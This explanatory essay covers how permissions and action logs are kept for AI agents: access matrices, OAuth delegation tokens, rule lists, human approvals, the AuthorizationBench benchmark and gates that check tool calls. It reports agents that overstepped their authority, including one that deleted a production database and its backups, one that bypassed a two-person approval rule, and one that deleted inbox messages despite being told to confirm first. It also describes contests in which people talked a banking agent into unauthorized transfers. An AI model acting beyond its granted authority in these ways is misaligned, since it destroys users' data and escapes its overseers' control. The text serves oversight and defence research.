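# Authorization records and action logs in AI oversight

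## Two kinds of record and how each can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send email or run commands with little supervision. People who oversee agents rely on two kinds of record. An authorization record is a statement of what the agent may do, made by someone entitled to permit it. It may be a rule, a grant, an approval or an instruction. An action log is a record of what the agent did. These records go wrong in different ways and need different corrections, but people can easily treat one as a substitute for the other because the two can contain almost the same words.

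### The shopper and the detective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference in section 32 of *Intention* (1957) with a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the list is correct and the mistake is, in Anscombe's words, "in the man's performance". When his wife points out the margarine, he can't fix the mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the detective's notes have butter where the man bought margarine, the notes are wrong, and the detective should correct them by making that change.

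In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle retold the story so that the shopper and the detective leave the shop with identical lists: beans, butter, bacon and bread. Nobody could tell the lists apart from the words alone. Searle called the difference "direction of fit". The shopper has to make the world match the words, as with orders and promises, while the detective has to make the words match the world, as with statements and descriptions. A text like the shopper's list is normative, meaning that it sets a standard for conduct. A text like the detective's is descriptive, meaning that it is true or false.

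Authorization records set what an agent is allowed to do, and action logs describe what it did. If an agent acts outside its permission, the fault lies in the action, and an administrator who later widens the permission to match does not correct that fault. If a log differs from what happened, the log is wrong, even if the agent had permission for the action logged.

The analogy is limited because most authorization records only give permission, while a shopping list is an order. A man who forgets the bread has failed, but an agent that may read forty files and reads only two has broken no rule. Instructions are the exception, because an agent told to summarize all forty files has failed if it stops at two.

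### An agent with one folder

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a document agent that is allowed to read one folder, summarize it and email documents. In a simpler version of this case, a law firm's agent is allowed to read the files in a folder of leases but not to delete them.

The firm's administrator issues a grant, a recorded permission for a named agent to take stated actions during a stated time. This one lets the document agent read files in the folder "Leases" from 1 to 31 March. The scope of an authorization record is the set of actions it permits, which here is reading any file in that folder during March. Deleting files is outside the scope because, by convention, anything a grant leaves out is forbidden. No such convention applies to instructions in ordinary English. If the instruction is "Tidy up the folder", the agent, and later the auditor, must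 guess whether it included deleting duplicates.

The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. After the agent opens a file, the harness might log the date, the time, the agent's name, the word "read" and the file "unit-7". The firm may also install a gate, a component that checks each action against the authorization record before allowing it, and so cannot work without that record. It may also appoint a monitor, which is a person, program or model that reads the agent's actions, live or afterwards, and flags some of them. A monitor can work from the log alone, but because the log does not contain the permissions, it can then flag only what looks odd or harmful.

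### Four combinations

Any action the agent might take in March is either inside or outside the scope, and it either happens or does not. In the table, we assume for now that both records are accurate.

| Action | Example | What an overseer learns from the grant alone | What an overseer learns from the log alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, happened | The agent reads unit-7 | The agent may read the file; whether it did is unknown | The agent read the file; whether it had permission is unknown |
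| Permitted, did not happen | The agent never opens unit-9 | The agent may read the file; whether it did is unknown | Nothing: the log has no entry |
| Not permitted, happened | The agent deletes unit-7 | The agent may not delete the file; whether it did is unknown | The agent deleted the file; whether it had permission is unknown |
| Not permitted, did not happen | The agent never deletes unit-9 | The agent may not delete the file; whether it did is unknown | Nothing: the log has no entry |

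When people ask for logs, they usually have forbidden deletions in mind, but a log alone does not identify these because their entries have the same form as those for approved deletions. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent shuts down a rented server. An auditor with the log knows what happened but not why the agent had authority to do it. The agent may have acted on invented facts, the software that applies the rules may have failed, or a person may have wrongly approved the request.

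A permitted action that never happened leaves no trace in the log. That matters most when the permission was a mistake. Suppose the administrator had ticked "delete" by accident and the agent never used it. The log would show a month of the agent harmlessly reading files, with no hint that it could have emptied the folder. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* explains why such mistakes last: too little access stops people working and so draws attention at once, while too much goes undetected until there is an audit or an obvious attack. The configuration of Zhao's document agent, for example, lets it email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. An auditor can learn this from the configuration on the first day, but can't learn from it whom the agent wrote to in March.

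When the authorization record is an instruction, a missing log entry may mean the agent failed to do something it was told to do. If the firm told the agent to summarize every lease and it skipped eleven, the log has no entries for those eleven. Someone has to compare the log with the instruction to notice the omission.

When a forbidden deletion did not happen, the agent may never have tried to delete anything, or it may have tried repeatedly and been refused by the gate each time. The folder looks the same in both cases, so the firm needs a decision record to tell them apart. A decision record shows that a particular request was allowed or refused, whether or not the action followed. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990), a draft for a US National Academy of Sciences report, described auditing services as recording every attempted access "whether authorized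 or not".

Real logs are not always accurate. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, and completeness, which means that every event was recorded. A log fails on occurrence if it has an entry for a reading that never took place. It fails on completeness if the agent deleted a file and the log has no entry for it. The second fault is harder to investigate because there is no entry to examine. The absence of an entry may mean that the agent did nothing, or that it did something the log missed.

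An authorization record cannot be false about the agent's conduct, because it does not describe that conduct. It can still be defective if the person who issued it had no right to, or if its wording permits more than anyone wanted. A stored grant also has a descriptive part. In Zhao's case, the firm's server holds an entry recording that a named user approved a grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The permission is normative, but the record of who approved it and when describes an event. Like any log entry, that description can be false because of forgery or a faulty clock.

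### The access matrix and the "gold standard"

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) described a formal model of permission in computer security, a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, a context with its own set of powers, such as one user's programs. Each column stands for a protected object, such as a file or a terminal. The cell where row *i* meets column *j*, written A<sub>i,j</sub>, lists what domain *i* may do to object *j*, such as "read" or "write". In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns a file, can read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 permission to read it. When a domain tries to read a file, the program that manages files checks the cell and refuses if "read" is not there. The model also has rules about who may change the cells. The owner of a file, for instance, can add permissions on that file for any domain, so the matrix records who may grant permissions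 as well as the permissions they have granted.

The law firm's grant is one cell of such a matrix, in the agent's row and the folder's column, containing the single word "read". The matrix does not record events, so a domain's cell for a file is the same whether the domain has opened that file a thousand times or never.

Lampson came to describe security as resting on three mechanisms, which he called the gold standard because their names begin with "Au", the chemical symbol for gold. Authentication establishes who is making a request, authorization determines who is trusted to do which operations on an object, and auditing keeps a record so that people can later work out what happened and why. Recent work on AI agents also separates who is asking from what they may do. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes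 evidence of an agent's identity from evidence that a particular request satisfied a policy, and both from evidence of what the agent then executed.

Lampson's lecture slides *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (2006) show how close the wording of the two records can be. One sample rule is that Jones may pay invoice 432 from account Q34. Changing "may pay" to "paid" turns the rule into a log entry. The sentence still names the same person, invoice and account, just as the shopper's and the detective's lists name the same groceries.

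Definitions of auditing differ on what it should record. In the 1990 draft, Lampson defined it as recording "who did what to whom", which produces an action log. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, he defined it as auditing the decisions of the guard, his word for the gate (others say reference monitor), which produces a decision record. The two records can differ. Lampson gave the example of code that reads a file but also changes its contents, which makes the system insecure however well the guard works. The decision record would show a permitted read, even though the file had been altered. For agents, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat it as a central open question whether the action that passed the check is the action that ran.

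### What was meant, what was written and what was done

Each authorization record has a principal, the person or organization for whom the agent acts, whose intentions are separate from both that record and the action log. Lampson's 1990 draft lists reasons why a system's operation departs from its owners' intentions: people make mistakes, systems have errors and weaknesses that attackers can use, someone translates a broad policy wrongly into detailed settings, and owners change their minds. Translation can go wrong even when people are careful. Bishop and Peisert observe in *Your Security Policy is What??* that systems rarely enforce an organization's policy precisely, and that the organization's many configuration files make it hard to work out which policy they do enforce.

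Some of what a principal intends cannot be expressed in the settings. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008), a study of insiders who abuse their access, gives the example of a rule that Yasmin may read medical records to treat patients. A computer cannot determine whether the person at the keyboard is Yasmin, or why she wants the file, so it can only enforce the rule that the account "yasmin" may read medical records. If Yasmin reads them to sell the contents to insurers, the configured rule permits each reading and an accurate log records it. An auditor who compares the two finds no discrepancy, although Yasmin has broken the hospital's policy.

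Bishop and colleagues sort such gaps using a four-level hierarchy from earlier work by Carlson. The top level is the ideal policy, which takes purpose into account. Below it are the policy that a computer system could express, the policy that someone actually configured, and whatever the system makes possible in practice, including through software flaws. Problems can arise between any two levels. A colleague who uses the password taped to Yasmin's monitor exploits the gap between the ideal policy and what the system can express. A former employee whose account still works benefits from a configuration that nobody updated. An attacker who uses a software flaw gets past a correct configuration. All four levels concern what may or can happen, so the hierarchy does not include action logs, which record what did happen.

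Comparing an authorization record with an action log therefore tests only whether what was done matches what was written. If a permission is broader than its author intended, actions within it will still pass, and someone has to find the error by checking the permission against its purpose. The test can also flag actions that the principal was happy with. In Zhao's case, the agent sends an email after a user confirms it in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires a grant from its authorization server, and the server has none. The email broke the policy, but as Zhao points out, the user may still have wanted it sent.

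The principal often states the purpose when instructing an AI agent, because the instruction is in plain language, such as "summarize these leases for the client's renewal talks". This gives an auditor more information than the account name "yasmin" would, but it gives a gate little to check. Zhao counts rules that depend on meaning, such as a rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information", among the things that can't be checked using policy texts, grants and logs.

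## How permission is written down for an AI agent

The law firm's grant specifies an agent, a folder, an action and a month, and a program can check all four. Many permissions are harder to apply. Some require a person to be present to approve each action, and a program can do little with an instruction in ordinary English until a person or a model has interpreted it.

### Rules about tools, files and networks

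The most exact records list the tools an agent may call and the places where it may use them. For the law firm's agent, an administrator might write:

```
allow   read_file     /leases/*
allow   send_email    any recipient
deny    delete_file   everywhere
deny    network       all except the mail server
```

Developers write lists of permission rules for their own agents, and companies can set them centrally. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how rules in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can allow an action, deny it or make the agent ask first. The rules cover tools, commands, file paths and network domains. A program can apply them without judgement because it only has to check whether a name matches.

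Allowing a tool by name can permit more than the author of a permission list intended. If the list bans `delete_file` but allows shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), the agent can still delete files by running one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 published incidents. In one, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing a single project's cache when it ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition.

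A list also omits any tool its author had never heard of. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that lets them discover new tools while running. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description match what it does.

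### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password. Once the user consents, an authorization server issues an access token, a piece of signed data that the program sends with its requests. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that agents now often impersonate their users, so a service can't tell the two apart. South recommends delegation instead, with a token that identifies both the user and the agent.

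Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a token of this kind. Adapted to the law firm, its main fields might be:

```
sub     m.ortiz           the user who consented
act     lease-agent       the agent acting for her
azp     firm-assistant    the application that asked
aud     document-server   the service that accepts it
scope   read:leases       what it permits
exp     4 March, 15:00    when it expires
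```

In the draft's procedure, the document server refuses the application's first request. The application then sends the user to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier. If the user consents, the application receives a temporary code, which it exchanges for the token by presenting the agent's credential. Before issuing the token, the authorization server checks that the agent is the one the user approved. The draft recommends that a consent screen name the application, the agent and the scopes, but makes the screen optional.

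The draft expired in February 2026, and the format remains unsettled. The `act` field comes from an established standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which covers both impersonation and delegation. McGuinness (2026) objects in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent someone acting for someone else. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes combining several OAuth extensions to cover policies, evidence of consent and chains of delegation.

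Tokens often grant more access than a task needs. The scope `read:leases` covers every lease, even when the task concerns only one. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a coding agent at the company PocketOS used a token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete production data, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

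Access can also outlast the reason for it, or pass to an agent that was never meant to have it. Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. That access let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and the agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

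Cancelling a permission is harder when agents pass authority to other agents. Some token formats let an agent copy its token for a sub-agent, with narrower permissions, without contacting the issuer. South notes that if the user then withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to cancel the copies. Limiting a token to a fixed number of operations can limit the damage done before it is cancelled.

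### Policies over tool calls

A tool list can allow email or forbid it. A policy language can add conditions on each call, including its arguments, which are the details that the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. The firm could write:

```
allow send_email
  when recipient is "outside counsel"
  and every attachment comes from /leases
  and fewer than 5 emails have gone out today
```

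South describes administrators or users setting budgets, tiers of data access and limits on how fast an agent may make requests. Yan cites Progent, a research system that generates rules for tools and their arguments, but notes that most such systems define permission in technical units meant for developers.

These policies can settle many cases in advance, but only using conditions a program can test. The sample policy would block an email to a stranger, but it would allow an email to the outside lawyer that included a tenant's bank details, even though the task did not call for them. A policy also needs a default for cases its author did not foresee. In a prototype Yan built, the software asks the user when no rule applies.

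The prototype lets people write rules about consequences, such as "never delete", and uses a language model to identify each tool's consequences. On 100 tools it had not seen, the model's main label matched the human reviewers' label 90% of the time. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. It missed them because the rules relied on descriptions of the tools, and some of those descriptions were wrong.

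### Approvals of single actions

An approval can be the narrowest permission of all, since it may cover one email to one person:

```
request    email the unit-7 summary to outside counsel
decision   approved by m.ortiz, 6 March, 14:20
valid      once
```

The user makes the decision, but usually based on a description that software has written. If the description omits an attachment, it is unclear whether the approval covers that attachment. For agents that work while the user is away, South recommends a protocol that sends the request to the user's device with a message explaining the proposed action.

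Google's Agent Payments Protocol records approvals as signed mandates. An "Intent Mandate" records the user's general instruction, and a "Cart Mandate" records approval of a particular purchase. For tasks the user has authorized in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. An auditor would need to know whether a Cart Mandate records a person's decision about the purchase or the agent's determination that it met those conditions.

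The main problem with approving each action separately is that there can be too many to review. South imagines an analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which could produce hundreds of requests within seconds. Someone who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Wang and colleagues add that a system may have no approval step for the one operation that matters. They describe a financial firm where this allowed an agent to export 45,000 customer records after a request phrased as routine administration.

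### What people choose when they write the rules

Rules written in advance ought to reduce the number of approvals and stop people from clicking "yes" without thinking. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

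The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

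| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than those helped by a model, though the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

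Participants postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Coarse categories may be part of the explanation. A person who wants the agent to pay for an airport ride but not a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending, and "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Coarseness doesn't explain the rules on private information, where every action in the script was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" there, though they couldn't have known beforehand that every action would be overreach. Participants also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take.

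These approvals may not all have been mistakes. Yan defines overreach by the original task, but an approval is also a later authorization record. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and they may have wanted the call made. An auditor would find many violations if they went by the original task, but none if they accepted the approvals. The experiment involved no real money or data, and it can't explain why the rule-writers approved more. But it does show that people who can set limits in advance may put off most of the decisions and then approve much of what they are asked about.

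### Instructions in plain language

The least exact record is the request itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user called Emily, who might write:

```
Look through my work inbox and suggest which
messages I could archive or delete.
```

Anyone can write such a record, and it can express a purpose that no tool list could. It also leaves a lot to the agent's judgment. In the story, the agent returns its suggestions but has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. Emily has lost nothing she needed, but she had asked only for suggestions.

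Zhang and colleagues list five ways in which the principal's own words or settings can mislead an agent. An instruction may state an outcome without a stopping point, or contain a phrase with two plausible readings. An old instruction may still look valid after circumstances have changed. Goals may conflict with no indication of which takes priority, and a standing setting may contradict today's request.

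Agents sometimes violate clearly worded instructions. Wang and colleagues report that Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox after she told it to "confirm before acting". In such cases the prohibition reaches the model through the same channel as the task, and Wang and colleagues argue that the agent weighs it against other requests instead of treating it as binding.

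South suggests having a model translate plain instructions into formal rules, which software can then apply. The user would approve the plain instruction, and the system would enforce the translated rules. These rules limit the agent even if it misunderstands the request, but the translation can be wrong.

### AuthorizationBench

To measure how often agents go beyond plain-language instructions, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They began with 44 documented cases from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" with three parts, (*I*, *C*, *O*). *I* is the principal's instruction. *C* is a set of completion criteria, and an agent completes the task if it meets at least one. *O* is a set of actions outside the authorization, and a run counts as a violation if the agent performs at least one.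 The out-of-authorization rate is then:

rate = runs in which the agent performed any action in *O* ÷ all runs

Whether an agent completed its task and whether it stayed within its authority are separate judgements. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority by using the principal's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

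The researchers created another 242 tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time, such as its setting or the pressure on the agent, which brought the total to 286. The agent receives *I* but never sees *O*. The contract is a fuller record than most users write because the researchers already knew how an agent had gone wrong when they listed the forbidden actions.

The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated services. The sandbox leaves the forbidden actions possible, because blocking them would hide whether the agent would have held back. The researchers also checked that an agent could finish each task without any forbidden action. A language model played the principal. It answered only when contacted and refused any proposal to do something in *O*.

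Zhang and colleagues ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 sampled runs about whether the agent had exceeded its authorization. In one of the disagreements, an AI agent told to send a booking agent the dates of some shows also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. Neither reviewer disputed what the agent had sent, but only the human thought it exceeded the instruction.

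Agents went outside their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Runs that completed the task had violations about as often, at 19.1%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

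In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a shortcut that saved steps (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

Many safety tests check only whether an agent's actions cause harm. Emily's agent would pass such a test, because the emails it deleted were worthless. The benchmark includes 101 tasks in which overstepping does no direct harm to safety or privacy, and these accounted for 481 of the 1,315 violations (36.6%). A harm-based test would have missed all 481. In 91 matched pairs, the violation rate was 17.9% when overstepping would do harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. So there is little sign that the agents overstepped only when they could tell it was harmless.

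Agents that consulted the principal before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. This is weak evidence that asking keeps agents within their authority. The agent asked the principal something in 313 of the runs with violations, and in 214 of those it asked only after the first violation. The simulated principal was also always available and consistently refused forbidden proposals. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of overreaching actions, so consulting a real person may offer less protection.

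All 286 tasks derive from cases where an agent had already overstepped, and 118 of them include malicious material. Zhang and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim about everyday use when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. However, the score counts only the actions listed in *O*, so an agent that overstepped in some other way would pass.

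### What users complain about

Users' reports suggest that these failures also occur outside the laboratory. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. They found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. In 498 of them (7.5%), the agent had taken actions outside the intended scope of the task. In another 276 (4.2%), it had done something consequential or hard to reverse without asking. Only 81 were complaints that an agent had asked unnecessarily.

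Mittal and colleagues say these counts of complaints do not measure how common the failures are. People post about what annoys them, and most of the posts came from forums about coding or running models at home. The counts also leave out failures that users didn't notice. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected the kinds of failure they rated as more serious to be harder to spot. Wang and colleagues' incidents also include only failures that became public. In 261 of the 695 incidents, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in 44 a permission given for one purpose spread to other purposes.

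Mittal and colleagues asked the survey participants what they would change after a failure. The most common answer was to change the instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured rewriting instructions or checking the work themselves.

### Reading a permission before the run

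An auditor can examine an authorization record before the agent acts. At Amazon, a review of Kiro's access could have revealed that the agent would have an engineer's permissions and could bypass the two-person rule. In Yan's experiment, anyone who read the rules in advance could have seen that most of them settled nothing. An auditor can also notice that a standing setting contradicts a new instruction, or that a token will stay valid long after the task ends.

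An auditor learns more from a permission record that spells out what the agent is allowed to do. At PocketOS, a token meant for managing domains could also delete a database. The token's purpose gave no hint of this, so someone would have had to look up what the service allowed the token to do.

An auditor can't tell from the terms, even clear ones, whether the agent will stay within them. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. In 175 of the 720 combinations of task and agent, at least one of the three runs included a violation. Their totals imply that some agents overstepped on one attempt and not on another, although the instruction and the list of forbidden actions didn't change.

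## Gates and sandboxes that enforce permission

An agent can break a clear rule in its instructions, so a company that doesn't want to depend on the agent's restraint can enforce the rule outside the model. It can check each action with a gate, or use a sandbox to make some actions impossible. Either one enforces the authorization record as written, including any mistakes in it.

### The reference monitor

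In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that the operating systems of the time could limit the damage from accidents, but a hostile user could write a program that took control of the whole system. The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a record of what the user may do.

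A reference monitor has to meet three requirements. The system must invoke it for every access request, because a check that programs can skip offers no protection. Users and their programs must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or they can't know whether it works as intended.

These requirements concern enforcement, not the permissions themselves. A textbook chapter, *Access Control Fundamentals*, distinguishes the specification of who may do what from the reference monitor that enforces it. Lampson's access matrix is one such specification, and the reference monitor checks each request against the relevant cell. If someone has put "delete" in the wrong cell, even a perfect reference monitor will allow the deletion.

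All three requirements are harder to meet with AI agents. Shell commands let an agent bypass a gate on the `read_file` tool, just as they let it bypass a list of banned tools. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a warning from the chipmaker NVIDIA that once a tool call starts another program, controls inside the agent's application can no longer track what happens. An agent that can edit files might also edit the gate's settings, so some designs run the gate as a separate process that the agent can't reach.

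The gate must be small and testable, which rules out a language model because nobody can test its responses to every possible input. Uchibeke's gate only compares numbers and checks whether items are on a list, so its decisions are predictable but the rules it can apply are limited. For example, it would need extra machinery to allow a payment only if the requester's manager has approved it, the account is in the same jurisdiction and the amount is below a 30-day average.

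### From tool call to decision

Uchibeke defines the job of a gate as a function:

authorize(*T*, *P*, *Π*) → (*D*, *L*)

*T* is the tool call, including its parameters and context. *P* is the agent's "passport", a signed grant that names the agent and lists its capabilities and limits. *Π* is a set of policy rules for that kind of action. *P* and *Π* together make up the authorization record. The function returns a decision *D* to allow, deny or escalate the call, and a signed entry *L*. *L* is a decision record, although Uchibeke calls it an audit log entry.

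If the law firm's agent requests to email its summary of unit-7 to the outside lawyer, the harness has to intercept the call before it reaches the mail tool and wait for the gate's decision. Several agent frameworks provide a hook for this, which lets other software run before each tool call. An attacker who tricks the model into requesting a forbidden email has not bypassed the gate, because the harness triggers the hook no matter why the model made the request.

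The gate then puts the call into a standard form, since a model can write the same request in many ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes three versions of a request to send one email: the original, one with the fields in a different order, and one with a space added at the end of the message and an empty extra field. The paper's gate, also called Faramesh, converts all three into the same string and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the string changes. Without a standard form, two requests for the same email could get different decisions, and an approval of one version might not match another.

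Fatmi claims that actions with the same meaning will have the same standard form, but the example covers only differences in formatting. Deleting a lease with `delete_file` and deleting it with a shell command would still look like different actions unless someone wrote a rule connecting them. A conversion can also discard too much. Removing a space from the end of an email rarely matters, but on many systems, removing one from the end of a file name makes it refer to a different file.

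The gate next looks up the permissions. In Uchibeke's algorithm, it denies the call if the passport is inactive or doesn't list the capability, or if no policy exists for it. It also denies the call if the agent's identity checks fall short of the level the policy requires. It then tests the call against each rule in the policy and denies it if any rule matches. If the call passes and the passport requires a person's approval, the gate escalates it. Otherwise it allows the call. The published software doesn't yet implement escalation, so anyone who wants a person to approve calls has to build that step separately.

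In this algorithm, the gate blocks any capability the passport doesn't list, but it allows everything within a listed capability unless a rule forbids it. If an administrator lists "send email" and forgets to write a rule about recipients, the agent can email anyone, as Zhao's document agent could.

A gate also needs a response for when it can't reach the policy or the service that stores passports. Uchibeke and Fatmi both make their gates "fail closed", meaning they block the action. In 200 tests of timeouts and emergency shutdowns, Faramesh denied or deferred every request. But failing closed also means that a fault in the gate stops the agent from working. Uchibeke therefore lets operators choose the opposite default during development or migration, and the gate logs that choice.

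Finally, the gate produces a decision record. Combining fields from the two designs, the record for the law firm's email might be:

```
time       6 March, 14:19:52
agent      lease-agent
request    send_email to outside counsel, 1 attachment
hash       41c7...e09a
policy     lease-email, version 12
decision   escalate: approval required
previous   9be2...5730
```

An auditor needs the policy version to know which rules applied at 14:19, since the firm may change them later. The last field is the hash of the previous record, which helps an auditor detect later changes to the sequence. The record doesn't show that the email went out. It may also be lost in a crash, because Uchibeke's gate saves about 9 milliseconds by returning its decision before it finishes storing the record.

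Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández asked how anyone can know that the action that ran is the one that passed the check. Faramesh addresses part of this problem by issuing a signed authorization that contains the request's hash. The component that carries out actions accepts a request only with a matching authorization. If the agent changes a message's recipient after approval, the hash no longer matches and the component refuses the request. Fatmi tried 10,000 times to reuse an authorization for a different request, and every attempt failed. However, the hash links the decision only to the request, so a faulty mail program could still send the approved message to the wrong person.

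### What tests of gates measure

Uchibeke tested a gate in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed payments to anyone and set high limits, participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the gate, presents these results as a comparison between relying mainly on the model and enforcing a strict policy.

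At the easiest level, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts. The gate allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. The attackers had fooled the model, but they didn't need to defeat the gate because its policy already permitted what they wanted. At the hardest level, the policy gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of zero, so the gate would have refused an honest customer too. The contest provides evidence that persuasive conversation doesn't change a gate's decision, but little evidence that a gate can stop fraudulent transfers while letting legitimate ones through.

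The test of another gate, Aegis, did include harmless requests. Aegis extracts the text from a tool call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies policies that the operator can configure. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, report three results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks chosen by researchers, in seven categories | All 48 blocked before they had any effect |
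| 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads | 1.2% false positives, or six calls |
| 1,000 consecutive calls, timed | Median delay of 8.3 ms; 99% took no more than 23.1 ms |

The delay is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond, so speed is a weak objection to gates. The false positives could be more of a nuisance, because at that rate an agent making 500 calls a day would have about six wrongly stopped, and someone would have to deal with each one.

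The perfect score against attacks is weaker evidence. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, a gate that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48. They weren't a random sample, and a real attacker could study the gate and adapt. Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", experts who try to break into a system. They can find flaws, but their failure to break in doesn't show whether the system is secure.

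The Aegis test also provides little evidence about how well Aegis prevents ordinary overreach. If the law firm's agent deletes a lease because it misunderstood "tidy up the folder", the call may contain nothing that looks like an attack. In that case, the firm's policies determine whether Aegis stops it. Nian and colleagues conclude only that checks before execution and protected records are practical to build, and say that one such layer doesn't solve agent safety.

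Fatmi reports a measure that bears more directly on whether an agent can get round the gate:

coverage = 1 − (actions that ran without valid authorization ÷ all attempts)

In normal operation, Faramesh scored 0.9993, which by this formula means that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without authorization. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software introduced deliberately. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the separate results for specific ways of bypassing the gate, none of which succeeded. This discrepancy matters more than a few milliseconds of delay because the system must invoke the gate every time.

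### Policies that a gate cannot enforce

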